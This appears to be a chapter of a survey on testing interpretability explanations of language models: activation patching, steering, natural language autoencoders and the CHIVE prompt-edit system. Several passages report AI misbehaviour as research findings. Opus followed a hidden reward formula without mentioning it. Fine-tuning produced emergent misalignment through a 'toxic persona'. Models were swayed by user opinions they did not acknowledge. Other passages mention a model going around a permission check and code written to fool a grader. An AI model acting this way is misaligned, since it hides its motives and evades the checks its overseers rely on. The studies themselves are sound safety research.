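Redwood Research gives the example of a network that takes three numbers as input. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B checks whether the second is, and the network answers "true" if either check succeeds, so the third number and component C do not matter. When the input is (5, 6, 7), a researcher can replace A's output with its output on (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both. C's output can come from any input. The method makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, working backwards from the network's output. If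 the hypothesis is right, the network's answers should be about as good as before.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether every opening parenthesis has a matching closing one. The researchers first claimed that three attention heads supply the important information, then added claims about how the heads compute it. On a scale where 100% is the network's normal performance and 0% is its score with randomly shuffled labels, two versions with part of the added detail preserved 88% and 84%, and the complete hypothesis preserved 72%. The complete hypothesis allowed more replacements, which made the test harder, so its lower score does not necessarily make it a worse explanation. A vague hypothesis can keep a high score because it rules out almost nothing.

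Researchers can use the scores to revise an explanation. Redwood Research also examined *induction* in a two-layer network. In induction, a network predicts B after A because B followed A earlier in the text. The standard account of how attention heads do this preserved only 35% of the performance. Revising the account to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, along with two other changes, raised the figure to 86%.

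A wrong hypothesis can still get a high score. If two properties always occur together in the test data, researchers cannot tell from the score which of them a component represents. The method can also miss a component that suppresses another, since scrubbing away its influence may improve the score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) instead uses separate statistical tests for whether a proposed group of components preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour depends on that group, and whether the group contains anything unnecessary.

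Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later wrote that its main contribution was a set of negative results, which led his group to give up interpretability research. He thought few others had adopted the method partly because it is a nuisance to implement and makes explanations look bad, in his view because they are bad. Another commenter replied that it had worked fairly well on very small models, including one that does modular arithmetic. Both views are a reason to report how much behaviour an explanation accounts for, as well as whether it had some effect, though neither shows that a partial explanation is useless.

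### Attribution patching

Each exact patch requires another run of the network. For a prompt of twenty tokens in the 62-layer model Gemma-3-27B, testing every layer and position would take 1,240 runs, and testing individual heads or features would take many more. *Attribution patching* estimates all these effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which calculates how sensitive an output is to each activation.

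The estimate multiplies the change in an activation by the sensitivity of the output to it:

$$\Delta m \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the original activation, $a'$ is the activation from the other prompt, and $m$ is the measure, such as a logit difference. If replacing $a$ with $a'$ would raise the activation by 0.5, and the logit difference rises by 3 per unit of activation, the estimated effect is 1.5.

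This estimate is accurate only if the sensitivity stays roughly the same throughout the change. Suppose a component affects the output only when its value exceeds 1. If its value is 0.2 in the original run, the sensitivity and the estimate are both zero, but an exact patch that raises the value to 2 could change the answer. Attribution patching can therefore miss important components and exaggerate the importance of others.

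*Integrated gradients* reduces the error by averaging the sensitivity at several points between the two activations. Geiger and colleagues show that, if the average is exact, the contributions of all the numbers in an activation add up to the effect of swapping it. Computing that average takes more work than the swap, so the method is useful only for finding how the effect is divided among many parts. Researchers usually rank the candidates by an estimate, then patch the top ones to measure their exact effects.

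### Where a user's opinion affects a model's reasoning

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to propose locations, then tests them with exact patches. The study examined how a user's opinion influences a model that does not mention it. Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B read accounts of personal conflicts and judged whether the author was in the wrong. Each account appeared with and without the sentence "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

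The added sentence lowered agreement with the dataset's labels from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma and from 72.3% to 62.5% for DeepSeek. In samples of 500 responses, only 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek acknowledged the suggestion.

The researchers took one finished response and ran it through the model twice, once after each version of the prompt. At every token, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible next tokens, and any difference had to come from the suggestion. Comparing two freely written responses would have mixed the effect of the suggestion with chance, because a model words its reasoning differently each time.

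They then trained a small network, the *edit module*, to change the activations at a middle layer so that one version of the prompt produced the probabilities of the other. For DeepSeek, this removed 47.8% of the difference between the two sets of probabilities. However, an edited activation can be close to the right one and still have the wrong effect. When they trained the module to reproduce the other prompt's activations instead, it matched those activations better but removed only 20.4% of the difference for DeepSeek, and it left Gemma's probabilities further from the target than with no edit.

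The researchers used integrated gradients to estimate how much each edit contributed. To check the estimates, they removed the five highest-ranked edits in each response and five random ones, one at a time. The median rank correlation between the estimated and measured effects was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.36 and 0.53 for ranking the edits by size. The correlations were lower in small samples that included every token, so the estimates are better at identifying a few strong candidates than at ordering the rest.

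Many of the highest-ranked tokens carried little meaning, such as indents and line breaks in Gemma's responses and punctuation in DeepSeek's. Words from the question, such as "wrong" and "author", also ranked highly. Im and colleagues therefore hypothesised that the suggestion influences the reasoning partly through activations at the question and at these filler tokens.

So far they had tested only the edit module's changes, and the original model might work differently. For the final test, they left the module out and copied activations at the proposed positions from a run on one version of the prompt into a run on the other. Patching the question and filler tokens together removed 16.2% of the difference in Gemma's probabilities and 19.3% in DeepSeek's. Across the tests, patching the proposed positions removed about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as patching an equal number of random ones.

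The comparison with random positions is good evidence that the proposed positions carry some of the suggestion's influence. But more than 80% of the effect remained after patching, so the hypothesis describes a minor part of the mechanism. Some of the remaining effect may come through other words in the response, or through later attention heads that attend directly to the suggestion in the prompt. The percentages measure changes in next-token probabilities in a response that was already written, not how often the same patches would change the verdict if the model wrote a new answer.

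## Testing by steering the model

Patching overwrites an activation with a value from somewhere else. *Steering* keeps the activation and adds a chosen direction to it. If a direction labelled "Texas" does represent Texas, then adding it to the activations on a prompt about another state should move the answer towards Texas, and subtracting it on a prompt about Dallas should move the answer away from Texas. A direction that represents something else, or that later layers don't use, should have neither effect.

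Steering adds a direction to the model's activations and doesn't need a second prompt. This is convenient when a hypothesis comes from a written explanation, because the researcher may not know which second prompt would supply the right activation for a patch. But the researcher has to choose how much of the direction to add, and a large enough addition can change the output for reasons unrelated to the direction's meaning.

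### Editing an explanation

An NLA's reconstructor turns any text into an activation, so a change of wording can become a direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this on the couplet about the carrot. They took a description of the activation at the line break and rewrote everything connected with the rabbit rhyme: "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". The reconstructor converted both versions into activations, and the difference between them gave the direction of the edit:

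$$\Delta = \tilde{h}_{\text{edit}} - \tilde{h}_{\text{orig}}$$

They then added this direction to the real activation $h$, at the line break only:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

Dividing $\Delta$ by its length leaves only its direction, and $\alpha$ sets the length of the added vector relative to the activation. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vector is half as long as the activation.

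At that strength and above, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in about equal numbers. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were incoherent, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstructor may rebuild it poorly.

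Replacing the whole activation with a reconstruction from the edited description had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6, probably in part because replacement discards everything the description left out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* also points out that the reconstructor works from the state of a model that has just read a description inside a fixed prompt, which is not the state it has to rebuild. Steering subtracts one reconstruction from the other, which largely cancels the errors they share. It can also enlarge the edit beyond what the reconstructor produced, so its success on Opus may depend on exaggerating the change.

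The choice of layer may also explain the result, because replacement did work in Claude Haiku 3.5 at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. But the two models differ in other ways too.

### Changing a reward into a penalty

The edited description of the couplet contains the word "mouse", so the direction might just make the model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had planned a rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiment with rewards avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but a formula in its system prompt rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward.

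The NLA descriptions did mention it, most clearly at the ">" that closed the formula. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of that token, averaged the resulting directions and added the average only at that token. They repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions. The model gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

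Promoting the word "penalty" would not by itself produce odd numbers, so the edit changed something the model uses before it chooses an answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to be a belief about the reward, but a simpler explanation is that the direction may only erase the information about the reward. The model gives odd numbers when there is no formula, so erasing that information would have the same effect as turning the reward into a penalty. The random vector makes general damage an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out this targeted kind. Asking for any whole number, odd or even, would help to distinguish erasure from a penalty. A model that represents even numbers as penalised should favour odd ones, while a model that has lost the information should return to its usual mix.

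Whether Opus 4.6 gives odd or even numbers also depends on small details of the prompt, and even on tiny numerical differences in how the computation runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the experiment does not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public API, which outside developers use to access the model. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check the result, and it provides little evidence about how Opus responds to rewards in ordinary use.

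### Doubt in a small open model

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) ran a related test on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning and often interrupts itself with "Wait" to check its work. An NLA described the activation at a paragraph break, and the last paragraph of its description predicted what would come next. Vitenko replaced that paragraph with one of two fixed texts, one predicting a doubt and the other predicting that the solution would continue, then added the difference between the two reconstructions once, at $\alpha = 0.25$. The figures are the share of cases in which the model's next paragraph began with a doubt.

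| Position of the break | No addition | Random vector of equal length | Continue edit | Doubt edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an ordinary paragraph | 8.8% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 35.1% |
| Before "Wait" | 96.5% | 94.1% | 74.2% | 96.7% |

The two edits serve as controls for each other because they come from the same descriptions and have the same size but push in different directions. Vitenko kept the strength low because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt, so the test could no longer show whether the meaning of the edit mattered.

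The "mouse" objection also applies here, because the doubt text includes the words "Wait, let me double-check that." The result also does not show that the NLA had described the activation correctly. In one example, the description quoted a sentence that does not appear in the model's reasoning. Vitenko did not test whether a handwritten text would work without any description around it, so the experiment is mainly evidence that the reconstructor can turn words into effective directions.

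A direction that works once may not work when applied repeatedly. Vitenko averaged the continue edits from 35 places in one solution and added the result at paragraph breaks throughout new solutions. This shortened answers to a set of school maths problems by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. Reversing the averaged direction produced more doubts, as expected, but a direction averaged from the doubt edits did not.

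### From Dallas to Sacramento

A researcher can get a direction from features without editing any text, and can use an attribution graph to predict what strengthening or weakening that direction should do. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues' graph contained one route from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", and another from "capital" to "say a capital". They weakened each group of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value.

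Weakening "Dallas" also weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Weakening "capital" also weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected "Texas". Weakening "say a capital" directly made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. General damage to the network would be unlikely to produce such different results.

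Lindsey and colleagues took the "California" features that changed the answer to "Sacramento" from the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas. They repeated the swap with other places and had to amplify the features more when the place was not a US state. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism the prompt had activated.

Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before they measured any effects, so they could not adjust the labels to suit the results. Their procedure holds features at the altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects on features below that layer agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer, because the procedure does not guarantee those.

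The researchers tested rhyme planning in the same model by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding a "green" feature taken from another poem. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. If the feature merely promoted the word "green," adding it closer to the end of the line should also have worked, so this result is evidence that the model plans the rhyme in advance. The model also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, as in "Upon the meadow's verdant green." Across 25 poems, lines ended in the injected word 70% of the time.

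A feature's label can also be tested on text that looks nothing like the original example. One feature in the graph for 36 + 59 appeared to handle adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It was also active in a list of academic references, where a journal's volume number ended in 6 and the year before its first volume ended in 9. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the model's predicted publication year from 1995 to 1998, as the label implies, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

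### A persona behind emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as computer code with security holes, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for its cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features:

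1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
2. They added each of these to the original model at 0.4 times the typical size of an activation, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
3. For each of the 40, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and chose the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.
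4. They selected the ten features with the strongest effect, and then worked out what each one represented.

The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training by assigning it a role. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm.

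The researchers formed their hypotheses here by comparing the models and tested them by steering, but they tested only whether a feature affects misalignment. They added the label "toxic persona" afterwards, based on several kinds of evidence, including the style of the steered answers. They did not predict that style in advance, whereas Lindsey and colleagues did predict "Sacramento".

Choosing ten features out of 1,000 by their effect on a set of prompts also makes that effect look larger than it would on new prompts. This bias affects the suppression result less, because the features had to work in the opposite direction and in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) has since used the same two-way design on open models, with the same 10% limit on incoherent answers.

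No single feature accounts for the whole behaviour. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. Wang and colleagues compared the types of misconduct each feature produced with those of the fine-tuned models, and none of the models matched any one feature. They also call their case fairly easy, because they already knew about the misalignment, could measure it automatically, and had a copy of the model from just before the misalignment appeared. However, the search did not depend entirely on the 44 prompts. When it used only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked among the 100 features whose activity had risen most.

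### Success and coherence

Early demonstrations of steering often consisted of a few striking examples. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) proposed two measures to replace them. The *intervention success rate* is how often strengthening a feature makes the matching content appear, such as a mention of coffee for a "coffee" feature. The *coherence–intervention tradeoff* compares the success rate with the quality of the text, which a language model scored for grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt.

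The researchers tried ten simple topics on four small models. At high strengths, every steering method produced repetition, and asking the model to write about the topic worked better than any of the interventions. Sparse autoencoder features needed large changes before they had an effect, which the researchers blame on noisy labels. For example, a feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes turned out to represent beans, so strengthening it only sometimes led to coffee. Steering can still be useful as a test, because a prompt cannot show what a particular direction means.

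A steered model can write fluently and still have lost some of its abilities. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models on seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal, and chose the strongest effective setting that lowered scores by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on any of three general tests. When the chosen settings were checked on new questions, only 37.5% of those chosen under the 1-point limit both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% under the 3-point limit.

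The criterion is strict because even the lower end of the confidence interval has to stay within the limit, so some of the failures at 1 point may come from having too few questions. But the settings that passed could still harm abilities outside the three tests. For instance, Vitenko's direction for continuing a solution seemed almost harmless on school maths, but on competition problems it lowered accuracy by 7 points in the smallest model, which also switched to Chinese in 37% of its attempts.

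### What a random direction controls for

Most studies compare a steering direction with a random one of the same length, because any large push may change the output. The random direction can also have an effect. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model towards or away from social events in the stories it wrote. At two strengths, a random direction reduced these events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. Relative to that random direction, the intended one raised them by 24 and 34 points and, when reversed, lowered them by 18 and 25. Comparing only with the unsteered model would have mixed the effect of the intended direction with the effect of a random push. A single random direction gives only a rough idea of what other random directions would do.

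Beating a random direction is also easier than it sounds, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the one under test. To examine intermediate cases, *SteerCheck* (2026) used 960 directions scaled to disturb the model's other outputs equally. It measured their similarity to the direction under test by the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

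Random directions produced 26.5% of the original effect on average. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the original produced around 70%, and the reverse of the original produced almost the full effect with the opposite sign. A direction can therefore differ greatly from the original and still have a larger effect than every random control. This matters for explanations because a roughly correct label will often correspond to a direction that overlaps with the true one.

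Related directions are a stricter control than random ones. Raj also built directions after shuffling the labels for which examples showed the behaviour, and these did much worse than the real ones. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested directions that represent a task and compared each with directions of equal length for other tasks. In a Llama model, the right direction had an effect of 0.82 on the study's scale, and the alternatives had at most 0.09. In a Qwen model, the right direction scored 0.54, but three alternatives scored 0.61 to 0.67. The random direction scored 0.18, so a study of Qwen that used no other control would have wrongly reported that the effect was specific to the right direction.

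A failed steering test is also hard to interpret. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) studied directions made by averaging the differences between paired examples. Steering worked more reliably when those differences pointed the same way. If they point in many different ways, the average represents none of them well, and steering with it can fail even when the model uses the concept.

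### Whether the model uses the direction

A successful test with good controls shows that a direction can change the model's behaviour, but the model may not use that direction without steering. Bhalla and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders and a method based on the model's output vocabulary changed activations in nearly perpendicular directions, even when both brought up the same topic. If such different directions can produce the same result, the result alone cannot identify the one the model normally uses.

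Successful steering also tends to involve unusually large changes. To turn a request for the opposite of "small" into a request for a synonym, Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym features to about six times their value in an ordinary prompt. The study of task directions also found that its steering vectors were much larger than the changes the models made on their own. When the study kept a task the same but swapped the answer labels, unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse. This suggests that the direction was pushing the models towards particular answers without changing which task they were carrying out.

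People can get the right output without having the right explanation. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, gave eight machine learning practitioners a tool for adjusting the features of image models. In one task, the model misclassified pictures because of a word printed over them. All eight corrected the model's mistakes, including some who had not identified the cause. Most participants suppressed features one after another, which can fix a prediction by luck after enough attempts.

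Removing the direction is a more direct test of whether the model depends on it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies the direction that separates one language from another, pairs steering with the following ablation:

$$h' = h - \big((h - \mu)^{\top} d\big)\, d$$

Here $d$ is the direction, with length 1, and $\mu$ is an average activation. The term in brackets measures how far the activation lies from the average along $d$. Subtracting it sets the activation's component along $d$ to its average value and leaves the orthogonal components unchanged. Testing whether Claude's Russian replies depended on a Russian direction requires removing that direction on the prompts Claude answered in Russian. Adding it to neutral prompts would show only that it can trigger a switch of language.

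Wang and colleagues came closer to this than most, because they found a feature that becomes more active during the harmful training and reduced the misalignment by subtracting it. But subtracting a fixed amount can push a feature far below its ordinary level. The fine-tuned models may have behaved better because the persona was gone, or because the researchers pushed them towards its opposite. Setting the feature back to its level in the original GPT-4o would distinguish between these explanations.

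## Testing by changing the prompt

Patching and steering require access to a model's activations, but a researcher can test an explanation using text alone if it attributes a behaviour to part of the prompt. The researcher edits that part, samples many responses to each version of the prompt, and compares how often the behaviour occurs. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" was a small test of this kind.

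The test works because a claim about a cause normally implies a prediction. If Claude replied in Russian because of the word "vodka", it should reply in Russian less often when the prompt is edited to remove that word. The edited prompt is called a *counterfactual prompt*. An edit with no effect does not always refute the claim, because another part of the prompt may be enough to produce the behaviour by itself. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues judge explanations by how well they help a reader predict the effects of such edits. This standard, called *counterfactual simulatability*, comes from a 2023 paper by Yanda Chen and others.

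Researchers need many samples because a model's responses vary even when the prompt stays the same. If the behaviour occurs at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ under the two prompts, and each prompt gets $n$ responses, the standard error of the measured difference is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With 30 responses to each prompt and both true rates at 50%, the standard error of the difference between the observed rates is about 13 percentage points. Chance alone would then produce a gap of 25 points or more in about one in twenty comparisons. With ten responses to each prompt, gaps of 44 points or more would be about as common.

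Editing a prompt can show that an input feature matters, but not where or how the network uses it, because changing one word can alter every activation from that word onwards.

### How CHIVE investigates a behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues automated these experiments in a system called CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It looks for odd behaviour in ordinary use and then tries to explain it:

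1. The target model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and rates how unexpected the behaviour is. If the behaviour is odd enough and occurs in at least 30% of the responses, Opus writes a yes-or-no question that identifies it in a single response.
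3. An agent running on Opus makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, one experiment at a time, and collects 30 new responses to each version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the yes-or-no question for every response.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers discard investigations with low scores.

The question stays fixed throughout an investigation, so the agent cannot redefine the behaviour to suit its results. The judge is also Opus 4.6 and may overlook the same things as the agent, but the measured rates do not depend on its judgments. An investigation costs roughly $1 to $2 in Claude model fees.

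### The misleading parameter names

One investigation began with a 50-line animation script that Gemma-3-27B had to explain. The script contains a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, which returns

$$\lfloor r \times \text{max} \rfloor + \text{min}$$

where $r$ is a random number from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and the brackets mean rounding down. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, the first term is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually worked through the steps correctly and then said that the range was 2 to 9.

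The agent suspected that the parameter names caused the wrong range, because "max" suggests an upper limit but the code does not use it as one. The table shows the approximate share of responses with the wrong range after each edit.

| Edit | Wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only "max", to "a" | 17% |
| Rename only "min", to "offset" | 7% |
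| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Tell Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |

The first rename shows that the names matter. In the other renames, neither "max" nor "min" alone causes many errors, but "upper" and "lower" together do, so the error depends on names that suggest a pair of limits rather than on those particular words. Changing the rest of the script makes little difference.

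The agent also rejected the idea that Gemma was avoiding criticism of the user's code, because the error often remained when the prompt told Gemma to look for bugs. But that instruction halved the error rate, a drop too large to attribute to chance. It may have made Gemma check its answer more carefully, or it may have reduced a reluctance to criticise. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the agent's written explanations to be partly wrong, so they use only the measured rates as correct answers when they evaluate interpretability tools.

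The same method can test the reasons a model gives for its choices. Qwen3-8B, writing out its reasoning, had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It said it chose *Phineas and Ferb* because the show was popular. It chose the show in 30 of 30 responses when the show was first in the list, but in only 4 of 30 after the agent moved it to the end, although the show was just as popular.

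An edit can change more than the researcher intended. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model flag experiments that altered several things at once, which removed about a tenth of them. They also had a second agent repeat each edit from a description of its purpose, such as changing an athlete to a musician, and kept the roughly 90% that gave the same result. This second check excludes behaviour that depends on exact wording, so it favours causes that concern meaning.

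### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues then used CHIVE's results to test whether interpretability tools help predict the effects of edits. Each test item was a claim that an edit would change a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped the cases in between. The false claims were plausible, since each came from a hypothesis the agent had chosen to test.

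A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It had only the transcript in the baseline, but in each of the other conditions it could also call one tool up to five times. An activation oracle answered its questions about part of the transcript. An NLA described the activations at up to 32 positions per call, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) listed the 15 strongest features at each position, with their labels. The predictor could not edit the prompt, patch or steer, because that would be running the experiment or something close to it.

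The table gives results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim received a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Available to the predictor | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
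| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The tools did not help with claims about Qwen3-8B either, whether or not that model wrote out its reasoning. Varying the number of allowed tool calls from two to ten, or the number of positions per call, made no difference. For short transcripts, the researchers gave the predictor an NLA description of every token, so poor choices of position could not explain the result. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool.

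Easy claims do not explain why the tools failed to help. On the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B, the researchers looked separately at claims where the transcript-only predictor had been unsure. The predictor's score fell from 0.87 to 0.78, and the tools still did not help. Nor did they help when the researchers restored all the claims that their quality checks had removed.

### Why the tools did not help

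One likely reason is that NLA descriptions rarely contain causal statements. Even a search of every token of the transcripts, instead of just the positions the predictor chose, found an explicit link between the edited feature and the behaviour for only 1.2% of the true claims. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its score by just 0.001. The predictor could apparently get the same information by reading the conversation.

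The tools did change the predictor's answers, mostly to "this edit will have no effect". With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not, so the two changes roughly cancelled out. A predictor may conclude that a link doesn't exist because the descriptions don't mention it, which is a mistake when they almost never mention links that do exist.

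In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals, but the user had not named a channel. Gemma chose "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Replacing that default stopped Gemma from choosing "xqc". The NLA descriptions suggested that Gemma was listing famous streamers, and xqc is one. Based on these descriptions, the predictor treated the default as irrelevant, and its probability for the true claim fell from 0.56 to 0.32.

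The NLA also helped when Gemma misread code recovered from a compiled program. Gemma's output explained the odd notation `*&a5` as a way to prevent compiler optimisation. Using only the transcript, the predictor answered that this explanation would depend on the surrounding code. The NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimisation but never recovered code, which suggested that Gemma had memorised the association. Given these descriptions, the predictor changed its answer. The new answer was correct, since Gemma produced the same explanation when the notation appeared alone.

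These results could mean that the activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt, as Bazzani and Mossing suggest, or that the tools fail to report it. There is evidence that the tools fail to report it for one narrow kind of edit, removing a hint. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* ran Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B on questions with and without a hint in the prompt. A linear probe on the activations could detect whether the hint had caused the answer. The NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and a reader could infer little about its effect from them.

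Sood's *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* found much the same with survey questions. Each model answered a question with and without some pressure towards one option, such as a statement that most people had chosen it. Sood then tried to recover three facts from the NLA descriptions with a simple classifier. The classifier scored at least 0.98 on the model's answer, 0.81 to 0.92 on the direction of the pressure where there was enough data to measure it, and only 0.58 to 0.60 on whether the pressure had changed the answer. On one set of questions where it scored 0.58, a probe using a single number from each of the same activations scored 0.77.

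Sood also added a true sentence to the descriptions, stating whether the pressure had worked. This helped the reconstructor no more than the opposite sentence did, so training for reconstruction does not reward the verbalizer for reporting the link. However, the probes were trained on labelled examples of one kind of influence and may have learned something simple, such as how unsure the model was before it answered. It would be much harder to build a probe for the thousands of unrelated causes that CHIVE found.

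### How far the negative result extends

Anyone able to sample from the model can answer CHIVE's questions by running it on the edited prompt. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat the test as a stand-in for cases where this check isn't possible. The interpretability tools may work better in those cases. Many of CHIVE's behaviours were small errors or odd choices in stories, while an investigation before a model's release may concern a model writing code to fool its grader, a behaviour that may be represented more clearly in the activations. Investigators also tend to report the most specific and surprising descriptions, which may be more informative than the average one.

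CHIVE's behaviours were also natural, caused by something in the prompt. The same kinds of tools did help in audits of models deliberately trained to have a flaw, where a concept with no source in the conversation can reveal the flaw. With CHIVE's behaviours, the cause is already in the transcript, but the reader doesn't know how it connects to the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that claims about what a model believed usually matter because they imply a prediction about what it would have done otherwise, though investigators often use the tools without asking about this. For example, if an NLA explanation suggests that a model saw its way around a permission check as legitimate, this is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it seen the workaround as illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive until an experiment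 on the prompt or the activations has tested them.

The tools might still be needed to suggest hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with the help of an NLA: the Russian replies, the misreported calculation, the planned rhyme, and a case where Claude kept repeating a wrong answer it had memorised. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause, and asked each model ten times for its five best guesses. For every behaviour, both models included the published cause in their first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts.

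This is strong evidence that a researcher should ask a language model for hypotheses before using an NLA. It probably makes guessing look somewhat easier than it is, because the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers and chose which details to include. The Russian replies were also harder than the other cases for Claude Opus 4.5, which ranked faulty training data first in only three of its ten attempts. Someone has to notice a behaviour before anyone can guess its cause, so the tools may still be useful for finding odd behaviour in large numbers of transcripts.

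### Training on the results of edits

Karvonen and colleagues also used the results as training data. After one of its own responses, a model received a description of an edit and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 of these questions and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Opus had investigated the smaller model, but the larger one investigated itself, so any improvement in the larger model could not have come from a more capable investigator.

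Both models improved on investigations they had not trained on, including ones based on simulated safety tests instead of ordinary conversations. Their scores came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's when it was given the same transcript. They also improved at recognising the influence of hints, although the training had not targeted this. In one set of questions, a user gave an opinion about who was at fault in a personal conflict. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing the opinion would change its answer. Afterwards, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of the cases where it had not. The larger model still rarely predicted a change, doing so in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

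The trained models do not seem to have used any special knowledge of themselves. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well as Qwen did, and the same was true with the roles reversed. Li and colleagues had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models on a narrower range of questions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this advantage may be fragile, or that it may need more training data to appear when the questions are varied.

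Training the models to write explanations worked less well than training them to answer yes or no. Their explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits, but misled stronger ones because the specific predictions in them were often wrong.

### Beliefs about being tested

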